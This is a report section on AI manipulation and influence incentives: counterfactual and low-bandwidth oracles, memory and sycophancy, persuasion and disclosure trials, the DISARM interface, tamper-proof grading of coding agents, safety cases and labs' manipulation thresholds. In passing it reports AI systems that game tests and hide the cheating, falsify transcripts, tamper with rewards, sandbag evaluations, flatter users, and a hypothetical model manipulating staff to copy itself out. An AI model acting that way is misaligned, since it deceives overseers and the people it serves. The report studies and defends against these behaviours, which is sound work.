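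The protection can disappear if approval depends on results. In the loan setting, the researchers replaced the overseer's estimate with the actual outcome after a frozen copy of the model finished the task. The model being trained soon learned to word its summaries to sway the frozen copy. A company could make the same mistake by approving replies according to how many users came back the following month, which would again reward the model for making users dependent, even though each score covers only one step.

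Approval from people is slow, so developers will want to automate it. Heath trained two simple classifiers, one to predict intended behaviour and one to predict tampering, and used the difference between their outputs as the approval. In the best run the agent never tampered, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. The runs were hundreds of times shorter than the originals, and an agent that usually fails has little opportunity to tamper. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether learned approval is safe, though it suggests that making it useful takes work.

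### Rewarding only the answers nobody reads

Some systems only answer questions, and their answers can still change the world. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a counterfactual oracle, whose reward never depends on an answer that anyone has read. Occasionally, at random, the software hides the answer from everyone, waits for the event and scores the answer automatically. The rest of the time the oracle's reward is zero, and people read the answer only after its episode has ended. In symbols,

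reward = I × S(outcome, answer)

where I is 1 if the software hid the answer and 0 otherwise, and S is a proper scoring rule. The oracle does best by predicting what will happen if nobody reads its prediction.

In the newspaper example, an ordinary forecaster does best by announcing a 0% or 100% chance that the bill will pass. If the bill would have a 30% chance with no forecast published, a counterfactual oracle announces 30%. Publishing that forecast raises the chance to 34% (0.1 + 0.8 × 0.3), so the forecast is slightly too low, but the oracle has no incentive to push the vote either way.

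The error can be much larger. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small network to predict the profits of 26 invented companies. If people read a prediction, the company's profit became the sum of 70% of what it would otherwise have been and 60% of the prediction. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 7.8 after a prediction of 6, and only a prediction of 10.5 would have come true. The network's error fell to zero on predictions that people did not read, but not on those they did.

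*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) objects to the method mainly because anyone who asks a question intends to read the answer, so an answer that assumes nobody will read it describes the wrong situation. The objection is strong for predictions about a vote or a share price, but it matters less for warnings. As Holtman points out, someone who asks about future risks wants the prediction to stop being true once people act on it.

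There are practical limits too. The software must be able to check the answer, so the question "will this treatment work?" is useful only if somebody tries the treatment whenever the answer is hidden. People must not ask a second oracle the same question after the first one's answer is hidden, because the first might then predict a world shaped by the second's answer. The oracle learns only from hidden answers, so if the software hides 1% of them, the oracle gets about one training example per hundred questions. Holtman's variant hides answers only inside the agent's planning model, so no real answers are withheld, but the model must correctly predict what would happen if nobody read the answer.

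Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, lets people read every answer but restricts the oracle to a short list of answers that its designers consider safe. A yes-or-no answer, for example, leaves little room for persuasion. But an answer from the list can still be self-fulfilling, as when the oracle picks a share and investors then buy it, so the design works best for questions whose correct answer doesn't depend on what the oracle says.

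Training must also reward each answer separately. Otherwise the oracle could spread a harmful message over several answers that each look harmless. Two oracles that each supply 5 bits of a 10-bit answer could do the same, unless somebody can check and reward the first half before asking for the second. The polarizing recommender chose among only three kinds of source, which is less than 2 bits per choice, but it still changed its simulated readers because its score covered thirty choices rather than one.

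More recent work applies the restriction to all of training. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) calls for "consequence-invariant" training, in which the effects of a predictor's answers never influence how it develops. This rules out rewarding a predictor for good results and choosing between saved versions by their accuracy after release, the kind of selection that made short-sighted learners steer in Krueger and colleagues' tests. The predictor may still forecast what its own answers would cause. *AI Safety* (2026) describes how such a predictor could supervise a separate agent by estimating the likely consequences of the agent's proposed actions, such as installing a software patch.

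Consequence-invariant training doesn't determine which answer to give when several would each come true if given, as in the bank-run example. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* suggests choosing the safer one where appropriate, so somebody has to decide what "safer" means. The paper also raises the possibility that training produces dangerous predictors before it produces an honest one.

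### Choosing a remedy

The choice of method depends on how the system could gain reward through influence. Path-specific objectives are best tried on a recommender with a good simulator of its users. MONA suits an agent that carries out long tasks with tools, provided reviewers can judge its steps. Neither will stop a chatbot from flattering people, because the person judging its responses rewards flattery immediately. Preventing flattery requires better judges. Removing an incentive also doesn't erase what a model has already learned, which for a language model may include manipulative habits.

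| Method | What it assumes | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter horizon | Influence costs something now and pays only later | Clickbait, flattery and anything else that pays at once |
| Context swapping | The copies stay alike and don't affect one another, and the learners are separate | Audiences that diverge, or one model serving everyone |
| Path-specific objective | The developer can identify the delicate state and estimate its default course, and accidental influence is harmless | Side effects, unlisted variables and poor estimates |
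| MONA | An overseer can judge each step without seeing its results | Single-step manipulation, a misled overseer, or approval based on outcomes |
| Counterfactual oracle | Software can check hidden answers and the oracle can't tamper with it | Questions whose answer changes a lot once people read it |
| Low-bandwidth oracle | Every answer on the list is safe, and the reward ends with each answer | Self-fulfilling answers, or harmful messages spread over several answers |
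| Consequence-invariant training | No effect of the predictor's answers influences its training or selection | Several self-consistent answers, or dangerous predictors partway through training |

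## Limiting what a deployed system can sense, remember and send

A company that builds a product on somebody else's model usually can't retrain it, but it can choose which sensors feed the model, how long the system keeps what it learns, what it may send, and who else informs the user or checks the work. In the control model, each choice weakens a different link in the loop.

| Measure | Link it weakens | Price | Route it leaves open |
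|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a sensor | From the person's state to the agent | A fitness coach without a camera can't correct a squat | Typed replies still reveal reactions |
| Shorten memory | From past reactions to the next message | A tutor forgets what a student has mastered | Trust, which the person remembers |
| Narrow the output | From the agent to the person | A shop assistant can't explain why a book would suit someone | The choice and order of what it shows |
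| Disclose the agent's aim | From the agent's message to the person's belief | Honest campaigns persuade less too | False or incomplete disclosures |
| Add an independent source | From the agent's message to the person's belief | The person has to spend time on it | The agent can speak last, or discredit the source |
| Measure success independently | From the agent's outputs to its score | Somebody has to collect the measurements | Weak tests |

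### Fewer sensors and shorter memory

Removing personal data from what a system can use would, on average, do little to make it less persuasive. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the large AI Security Institute trials, giving the models information about each person, such as their initial opinion and the reasons for it, added only 0.43 percentage points to the persuasive effect. A model told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by about 8 points.

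In *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026), 407 people decided on a flood-protection budget for a fictional city, and an assistant then argued against the experts' advice. The most persuasive version of the assistant was neutral in tone and didn't mention the participant's job or hobbies. Tailoring and warmth each made the assistant less persuasive on its own, but using them together restored its persuasiveness. The assistant announced that it was basing its explanation on the person's background, so subtler tailoring might work better.

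Averages are a poor measure of targeting, though. A model trained on simulated users' ratings still targeted gullible users when it had no notes showing who they were, but it did so less precisely. Removing data may therefore weaken targeting without ending it.

Rosenberg would also limit the use of emotional data, such as facial expressions and vital signs, and stop platforms from keeping records of behaviour. Augmented-reality glasses need to track the wearer's location, but they can do so without storing it. The two persuasion experiments above used only text, so they didn't measure how much a camera or eye-tracker would add to persuasion.

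Memory has a clearer effect. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) tested five models with three memory systems, which extract facts from old conversations and retrieve them later. The models were more sycophantic with these systems than when they read the old conversations directly, in large part because of the extraction step. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that plain conversation history often makes models more sycophantic too.

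*Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) describes how an agent accepts a user's claim, writes it into a profile, and relies on that note in a later chat without access to the original conversation. In tests on one model, fixing the stored note worked better than correcting the agent in conversation. A developer may therefore not need to delete all memory. Letting users read and edit the notes would preserve more of the agent's usefulness, though a user who believes a false claim will leave it in place.

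Deleting an agent's memory doesn't undo its effects on a person. In the earlier trust-and-belief example, an agent that does the same small favour every day needs no memory, because the trust builds up in the person.

### Narrowing what the agent can send

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested 2,012 eBook readers, who each chose a book to keep from a catalogue in which the researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. When a chatbot listed sponsored books first but showed only their original descriptions, 26.8% of participants picked a sponsored book. The share was 61.2% when the researchers told the chatbot to promote those books in its own words.

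Chance alone would give 20%, so the excess over chance fell from about 41 percentage points to 7 when the chatbot stuck to the original descriptions. The experiment changed the chatbot's instructions as well as its wording, and a chatbot that was still trying to sell might use the order of the list to do so. Still, restricting a shopping assistant to fixed descriptions, a milder version of the low-bandwidth oracle, looks like a strong measure. It would be useless for a tutor, which has to write its own explanations.

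### Banning loops that optimize influence

Rosenberg would ban real-time feedback loops in which an AI agent tries to optimize its persuasive effect on a person. The ban would remove the advantage of adapting to the listener, and results from Hackenburg and colleagues give a rough measure of that advantage. Conversations were 41% more persuasive than a single 200-word message with one model and 52% more with another, so the single message kept about two thirds or more of the effect. Part of the gap may be unrelated to feedback, because conversations lasted nine minutes on average and contained more material.

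A ban on loops would therefore leave a lot of AI persuasion in place. It might do more against a system that learns over months which tactics work on each person, but these trials didn't test such a system.

The bigger problem is that many useful services have the same structure, such as a maths tutor teaching fractions, a program that helps someone quit smoking, or a support chatbot trying to convince a sceptical customer that the router needs restarting.

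In a separate essay, Rosenberg (2026) proposes a narrower rule that would bar conversational agents from forming such loops to talk people into anything they hadn't explicitly asked for help with. Even with a request, closed-loop influence would be legal only for medical, health and educational uses, where people opt in case by case. Agents would also have to tell users whenever they speak for a third party such as a sponsor. Alternatively, the law could ban conversational advertising.

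Whether the user asked to be influenced is a sensible test. It allows tutoring for the student who asked to learn fractions and protects the man in the coffeehouse, who hadn't asked about cars. But the list of permitted uses seems too short, since it would exclude a budgeting app whose user has asked it to talk them out of impulse purchases. A request can also be too broad to protect anyone. A traveller who asks for help choosing between a train and a flight has invited influence, and the assistant with the undisclosed commission could claim to be providing it. The rule about third parties would prohibit that assistant's conduct.

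A rule about goals also misses feedback loops that nobody set up on purpose. A chatbot trained on thumbs-up ratings may learn to talk people into things without being instructed to. A regulator could instead examine which signal the system uses to choose or improve its messages. The tutor's signal is whether the student can solve a new problem, which a false explanation would normally make less likely. A salesperson's signal is whether the customer agrees or buys, which can become more likely whether or not the claims are true.

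Using both tests together would separate acceptable loops from unacceptable ones in most cases. A loop would be acceptable if the person asked for the change and the signal measures that change rather than agreement, purchases or return visits. The quit-smoking program passes if it counts cigarettes, but not if it counts hours spent in the app. A history tutor scored on whether students accept one interpretation of a war would fail, even though it is educational.

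### Telling people what the agent is trying to do

These limits matter more because people often miss manipulation. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) showed 34 young adults pairs of chatbot replies in 11 scenarios, with one manipulative reply in each pair. Thirty-one noticed when a reply pushed particular brands, but only 17 noticed excessive flattery and 19 noticed padding that dragged out the conversation.

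These figures are probably too optimistic, because the participants had a neutral reply for comparison and an interviewer asking about manipulation. In the book experiment, where people were just shopping, only 22.3% of those who talked to the openly promotional chatbot reported any bias. When the researchers told the chatbot to hide its intent, the share fell to 14.6%. Hiding the intent also made the chatbot less effective, but 40.7% still chose a sponsored book.

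Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested whether this helps. They had 1,500 UK adults talk to the same persuasive chatbot about a policy and varied only the information on the survey page.

| What participants saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's position, out of 100 |
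|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.6 |
| An "AI-generated" label | 13.1 |
| The label, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 |

The label added almost nothing because 98–99% of people said they had talked to an AI even without it. Disclosing the aim halved the effect, but it also made participants find the methods of the campaign behind the chatbot less acceptable and support stronger penalties against it. A health agency with a good case for vaccination would presumably face the same reaction. Disclosure also depends on the company telling the truth about its instructions.

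Disclosure worked less well for books. When people saw a warning that the chatbot would promote some products, together with "Sponsored" labels, 55.5% chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% without the disclosure, a difference that could be due to chance. One possible reason is that a sponsored book may still be good, so the label gave people little reason to reject it. The policy disclosure was more damning because it quoted an instruction to conceal the chatbot's goal.

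### The DISARM experiment

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, October 2026) tested warnings that appear during a conversation. 488 people in the United States asked a chatbot for advice on a topic such as managing money. The chatbot had a harmful hidden aim, for example steering them towards high-risk decisions. Participants sent seven to ten messages and rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

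For 238 of them, the DISARM interface interrupted after the chatbot's third reply to warn that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, tags under its replies labeled the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. Clicking on a reply highlighted the relevant phrase and explained the tactic and the hidden incentive behind it. A summary tracked the tactics across the conversation.

Beliefs moved an average of 15.3 points towards the chatbot's aim without DISARM and 3.3 points with it, a reduction of 78%. Shifts varied widely between people in both groups, so an average near zero doesn't mean that the interface protected everyone.

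The interface also lowered trust in the chatbot. Agreement that it had good intentions fell from 5.02 to 3.51 on a seven-point scale, which was reasonable because the chatbot was manipulative. Participants also rated it as less capable and were less inclined to follow its advice. General trust in AI assistants fell in both groups by the end of the study, after everyone had learned about the manipulation. The belief that such assistants have users' best interests in mind fell further among people who had used DISARM.

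About 40% of messages from DISARM users showed no resistance to the chatbot, and under 5% challenged its motives. The chatbot was also instructed to back off when someone resisted, which may account for some of the protection, so a chatbot that kept pushing might have more success.

DISARM would be hard to use in a real product mainly because its warnings came from the chatbot's own plan. Before each reply, the chatbot recorded which tactic and incentive it would use, and the interface displayed them. A company can't expect such a record from a model that learned to manipulate without being told to. The researchers also tried a separate classifier that read only the text, but its agreement with two human annotators was 0.01 to 0.11, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The annotators agreed only moderately with each other.

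False warnings could also do harm. Every participant talked to a manipulative chatbot, so the experiment can't show what happens when DISARM flags an honest one. If manipulation is rare, most alerts will be false even with a much better detector, and people may learn to ignore them or to distrust good advice. The study also lasted only one session, which is too short to show whether people get used to the warnings.

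### Second opinions

Noshin and colleagues found that some ChatGPT users detect flattery by checking its answers against independent sources such as other chatbots, web searches and books. This takes effort, and another chatbot may flatter them too. Checking also helps less when people use a chatbot because they have nobody else to ask. Users dealing with trauma or isolation often wanted the affirmation, so they would also lose something if the chatbot stopped giving it.

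Correcting an agent's claims afterwards seems to work better than advising people beforehand. In the flood-protection experiment, everyone read the experts' assessment first, yet most of those who initially approved the experts' budget rejected it after talking to the assistant. Advice given beforehand may be easy for an agent to argue away. By contrast, one correction given afterwards undid the effect of chatbots that had argued for conspiracy theories.

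### Keeping the score where the agent can't write

To guard against tampering, whoever scores an agent's work should use a record that the agent cannot write to. Suppose a school pays for a tutoring program according to its students' marks. If the program sets the quizzes and records the results, it can raise the marks by asking easier questions or entering higher numbers. The school can prevent both by writing and marking the exam itself and keeping the questions and mark book on its own system. This takes teachers' time and gives results once a term instead of every day. The program can also still drill students on the types of question that usually come up.

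In *Who Grades the Agent?*, Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues (2026) built much the same arrangement for coding agents. A separate component, which the agent's code cannot reach, holds the expected answers and decides the verdict. They converted 180 of 202 existing test tasks at a median cost of about $10 each, and the new verdicts matched the old ones in 98.7% of attempts. When they set agents to cheat, the system rejected 75% of the attempts. Most of the rest succeeded because the original tests were weak enough for a wrong solution to pass.

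How much cheating a protected record exposes also depends on what reads it. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) gave Claude models programming tasks that no honest solution could pass, so every pass was a cheat. Fixed rules applied to the protected record caught 27 of 55 cheats, while a language model reading the record caught all 55. The language model did equally well with only the agents' final reports, because every agent admitted the cheat when asked to write one. Before being asked, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 had mentioned none of their 52 cheats. Asking for a report is easy, but the record is still needed for agents that lie, such as the ones that falsified their transcripts in July.

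Ghosh also found that adding "This session is recorded." to the instructions cut Sonnet's cheating from 22 of 60 tasks to 6, with no loss of honest passes. Telling it not to write code just to fit the tests cut the number to 1. These sentences are easy to add, but they don't remove the incentive to cheat.

Some scores are based entirely on things the agent can influence. For example, if an assistant is scored by its user's opinion of it, every reply influences the score. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, proposed a remedy for systems still in training. The overseer gives feedback on an action chosen independently of the one the agent took. If tampering raises every rating equally, the action that caused it gains no advantage. That condition may fail with people, because a user whom the assistant has flattered for weeks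 may come to rate flattery higher and criticism lower.

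## Deciding whether a system is safe enough to release

After drawing the causal diagram, running the trials and limiting what the system can do, a developer can write a safety case to help decide whether to release it. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that using a particular system in a particular setting won't create an unacceptable risk. To write one, the developer must state a claim that could turn out to be false and show what evidence supports each part of it.

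### The claim and the arguments for it

*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi et al., 2025) sets out a safety case for manipulation. It covers a narrow situation, in which an AI company uses its own model internally and the model tries to manipulate employees into loosening its restrictions. Its example of a top-level claim is that the probability of the model copying itself out of the company is at most one in a million per year. The developer splits this claim by route, with separate arguments for manipulation and hacking. The same structure works for a public product, although some of the evidence is harder to get.

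The first possible argument is inability: the model could not manipulate people successfully even if it tried. The best evidence is a trial with people in a realistic setting, using a version of the model that doesn't refuse to manipulate. Dassanayake and colleagues suggest a standard of 99% confidence that the model succeeds in fewer than 0.1% of attempts at each task. If no attempt succeeds, the number of attempts *n* must satisfy

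0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.01

which means about 4,600 attempts per task. A single success raises the number to about 6,600.

A developer can also argue that the model lacks some ability that manipulation requires, such as planning, awareness of its own situation or an understanding of other minds. Dassanayake and colleagues consider this argument weaker because it assumes that the list of required abilities is complete. There is good reason to doubt that assumption, since the polarizing news recommender steered its simulated readers without understanding people.

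Both kinds of evidence fail if the model deliberately does badly on the test. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often than before. One check is to add random noise to the model's parameters. Noise normally makes a model worse, so an improvement suggests that the model was holding back.

In an argument from safeguards, the developer accepts that the model might try to manipulate people and argues that the protections around it would prevent serious harm. To test this, a separate team trains a stand-in model to manipulate people and runs it against the protections. The developer then has to show that the test was at least as hard as real use. The stand-in must be at least as skilled as the real model, and the people it targets must be at least as easy to manipulate as the most susceptible person the protections are meant for.

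A company might be able to test a system on its most susceptible users if they are all its own employees. The most susceptible users of a public chatbot include people in a crisis, whom researchers rightly keep out of trials. A safety case for a public release will therefore lack trial evidence about these people, and the developer should say so.

The remaining argument is that the model is trustworthy, meaning it could manipulate people but won't. Evidence can come from staged situations that give the model a reason and an opportunity to manipulate someone, or from training records that show manipulation becoming rarer. Dassanayake and colleagues think this evidence can support the other arguments but can't yet replace them, because a model that recognizes a test may behave well only during it.

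In 2025, some people argued that developers could still rely on a system's inability to manipulate people as evidence that it was safe to release. That is harder to defend in late 2026, at least for ordinary persuasion, because AI now beats human experts at changing minds in short text conversations. The agent that pressured an open-source maintainer in July failed, but one person's refusal to give in is weak evidence that a system can't manipulate people.

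Combining the arguments by multiplying their rates can underestimate the risk. Suppose a model attempts manipulation in 1 of 10,000 conversations, the safeguards miss a tenth of the attempts, and a fifth of attempts succeed when nothing blocks them. Multiplying these rates gives two successes per million conversations. But the attempts that get past the safeguards are probably the subtle ones, and those may also work best, so the true figure could be several times higher.

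### What the rules require

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned manipulative techniques that have the objective *or the effect* of materially distorting people's behaviour, if they cause or are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Under the European Commission's guidelines from the same month, the ban can cover techniques that a system learned in training without anyone intending it. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

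The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary and covers the developers of the most capable models. It lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that signatories must always assess, along with cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The concern is that a model could distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions. The Code sets no numerical limit for manipulation, so each developer defines its own.

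Google DeepMind (2025) added a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation in September 2025. Under version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, a model reaches this level if it can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes contexts, and if this could reasonably be expected to add harm "at severe scale" compared with a world without generative AI. The company calls the level exploratory.

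OpenAI tracked persuasion as a risk in its first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, but removed the category in April 2025. It said it would instead handle persuasion through its rules for how models behave, a ban on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

| Rule | What it applies to | What triggers it | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Any AI system on the EU market | Manipulation with significant harm, actual or likely | A ban and possible fines |
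| EU Code of Practice | The most capable general-purpose models, if the developer signs | Being such a model | The developer must assess the risk and set its own limits |
| Google DeepMind's level | Its own frontier models | Ability to cause severe harm through manipulation | A safety case and internal approval before outside release |
| OpenAI's framework since April 2025 | Its own frontier models | Nothing specific to persuasion | Usage rules and investigations |

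Other developers also treat manipulation as a separate risk. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) assesses it alongside cyberattacks and weapons, and Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) makes persuasion and manipulation one of seven risk areas.

Google DeepMind's rules leave a lot to the company's judgement. A model that reaches the level can still be acceptable if the company decides that safeguards have reduced the risk enough. It may consider whether other companies already offer similar models with weaker safeguards, because its own release would then add little risk. But if every company reasoned this way, none would have to improve its safeguards. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary, welcomes other parts of the update but criticizes the framework for relying on internal judgement with little external accountability.

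### How Google DeepMind judged Gemini 3 Pro

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) applies the level. The company ran a study with 610 people in the UK, using the same design as its nine larger studies. Of these people, 421 talked to a model that was instructed to persuade them and given a set of manipulative tactics it could use. The other 189 read cards with arguments.

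On most measures, Gemini 3 Pro changed beliefs and behaviour more than the cards did. It did not do significantly better than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and its results did not come near the "alert threshold", a lower bar intended to give warning before a model reaches the level itself. The company concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached this level or any of the others and was acceptable to release. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports the same conclusion for the next model. That model's largest odds ratio for belief change, relative to people who didn't use AI, was 3.6, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro.

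Neither document gives the alert threshold for manipulation as a number, so readers can't tell how close the models came to it or how reassuring 3.6 is. *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim*, an essay about the persuasion section of an earlier OpenAI system card, argues that a public summary is accountable only if readers can follow the main steps from the test result to the threshold and on to the remaining risk. The cybersecurity part of the Gemini 3 Pro report shows these steps more clearly. The model solved 11 of 12 hard challenges, which put it over the alert threshold, so the company tested it on 13 harder ones, and the model solved none.

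As in the larger studies, the odds ratio also depends on how persuasive the cards are. If 20% of card readers and 47% of the people who talk to the model change their minds, the odds ratio is about 3.5. If better-written cards had changed 35% of readers' minds, the odds ratio for the same model would be about 1.6. A company could move a model away from its threshold by improving the cards, without changing the model.

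The comparison with Gemini 2.5 Pro is weak evidence that the two models are equally persuasive. Even if 421 people had talked to each model, the study would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least about 10 percentage points, assuming the outcome happens around half the time.

Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues more often than its predecessor, including in simulated conversations where it was told only to help the user decide. Google DeepMind saw no evidence that this made the model more effective at manipulation and said it would keep monitoring the behaviour. Although this is the most relevant result for this report, it had little effect on the decision. Google DeepMind based that decision mainly on efficacy because the capability level it was assessing concerns misuse, where a person tells the model to manipulate others. That approach makes sense for a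 propagandist using a chatbot, but it leaves out a system that learns to manipulate people because its training rewarded it.

Google DeepMind has continued to assess manipulation separately. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) has a section of about 14 pages on manipulation, which includes independent external testing.

### Whether manipulation needs its own threshold

The best argument for a separate manipulation threshold is that a company has to test a model to know whether it crosses the threshold. Google DeepMind (2026) links its human studies to its manipulation level, and without such a level a busy company could easily skip an expensive trial. Dassanayake and colleagues add that defences designed for other threats will miss manipulation. A monitor that looks for malicious code won't detect an assistant that gradually persuades a team to relax its rules, since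 each message may look like ordinary help. They also warn that abilities can appear suddenly as models grow, so a company that waits for an incident may act too late.

A threshold for catastrophic risk may be the wrong tool for manipulation, which mostly does its harm slowly and which people can respond to. OpenAI's 2025 framework reserves its tracked categories for risks that are, among other things, measurable, severe, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. It defines "severe" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Google DeepMind's framework recommends against very costly security for models that reach its manipulation level, partly because the harm would develop relatively slowly and society could defend itself.

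A limit on persuasive ability would also restrict honest uses, because the same models can talk people into a conspiracy theory or out of one. A capability threshold also doesn't measure whether a model will attempt harmful persuasion. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* found that GPT and Claude models had improved on its test of whether models try to persuade people of extreme views, while Gemini had got worse. Refusals are one of the safeguards against misuse, but they don't change what a model is able to do.

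Supporters and critics of thresholds both have a point, and they are partly arguing about different things. A threshold is useful for deciding when to test a model and publish the results, even if nobody can yet defend a particular number. It is much less useful for judging whether a product is safe, because a model far below any catastrophic level can still cheat a shop's customers.

### A release decision for a shopping assistant

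Suppose an online shop wants to release an assistant that chats with customers, remembers them and recommends products. The shop built it on another company's model and trained it further on chats that ended in a purchase. All the results below are invented.

Before seeing any results, the reviewer writes down two claims. The first is that the assistant will not increase the share of customers who buy a *worse product* by more than 3 percentage points. A product is worse if it costs more than another in the catalogue and is no better on anything the customer asked for. The second is that the assistant will not treat customers worse because they are vulnerable.

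The 3-point limit is a value judgement, so someone other than the sales team should set it. For every million customers, it allows up to 30,000 extra bad purchases, which would cost customers €240,000 if they overpaid by €8 on each of those purchases.

The shop can't argue that its system is unable to manipulate customers, because the chatbot in the eBook experiment sold sponsored books so well. Its case for release has to depend mostly on safeguards.

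| Result | What it means for release |
|---|---|
| Customers in debt get worse advice than others with the same request | Stop |
| The assistant can edit the records of returns used to score it | Stop until the shop removes the access |
| The shop plans to retrain it every week on new purchases | Stop, or approve one fixed version only |
| A restricted version stays within the 3-point limit | Release with those restrictions |
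| The full version shows "no significant harm" in a small trial | Settles nothing |
| 92% of test customers call it helpful | Settles nothing |
| The underlying model is below its developer's manipulation threshold | Settles nothing |
| 200 employees try it for two weeks and report no problems | Settles nothing |

In the small trial, 12% of the 1,500 customers who shopped without the assistant bought a worse product, compared with 14% of the 1,500 who used it. The difference isn't statistically significant, but that doesn't show the assistant is safe. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.4 to +4.4 points, so the true effect could well be above the limit.

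The shop then tests a restricted version that shows only fixed product descriptions and keeps no information about a customer after the session. With 3,000 customers in each group, the shares are 12.0% and 12.5%, and the interval for the difference runs from −1.2 to +2.2 percentage points. The whole interval is below 3, which supports the first claim for this version.

The reviewer also runs the paired test described earlier on the full version, using 300 pairs of chats in which only one customer mentions being behind on the rent. The advice is equally good in 276 pairs. In 21 of the other 24, the customer in debt gets the worse advice, usually a suggestion to buy something more expensive on store credit. If mentioning debt made no difference, a result at least this lopsided against the customers in debt would occur by chance about once in 7,000 tests.

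This stops the release even if the average trial looks good. It is also the result most likely to create legal trouble, because steering people with rent arrears into more debt might be "significant harm" under Article 5, while overpaying by €8 probably isn't. The likely cause is the training on completed purchases. The shop should therefore retrain the assistant without rewarding sales, remove its ability to offer credit, and test it again on new pairs. Reusing the old pairs would show only that it had learned to handle those. The restricted version has to pass the new test too, since it could still choose which products to show.

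If 200 of the shop's employees try the system without problems, the true problem rate could still be up to about 1.5%, or 15,000 per million customers. Employees are also unlikely to resemble the shop's most vulnerable customers.

If the restricted version passes, the shop could first offer it to a random 5% of customers. The other 95% would serve as a control group, which deployed systems usually lack, so the shop could compare how often each group overpays, returns products or falls behind on payments. The reviewer should decide before the rollout starts which differences would make the shop withdraw the assistant, because once the assistant is in use, the sales figures will give people a reason to keep it.
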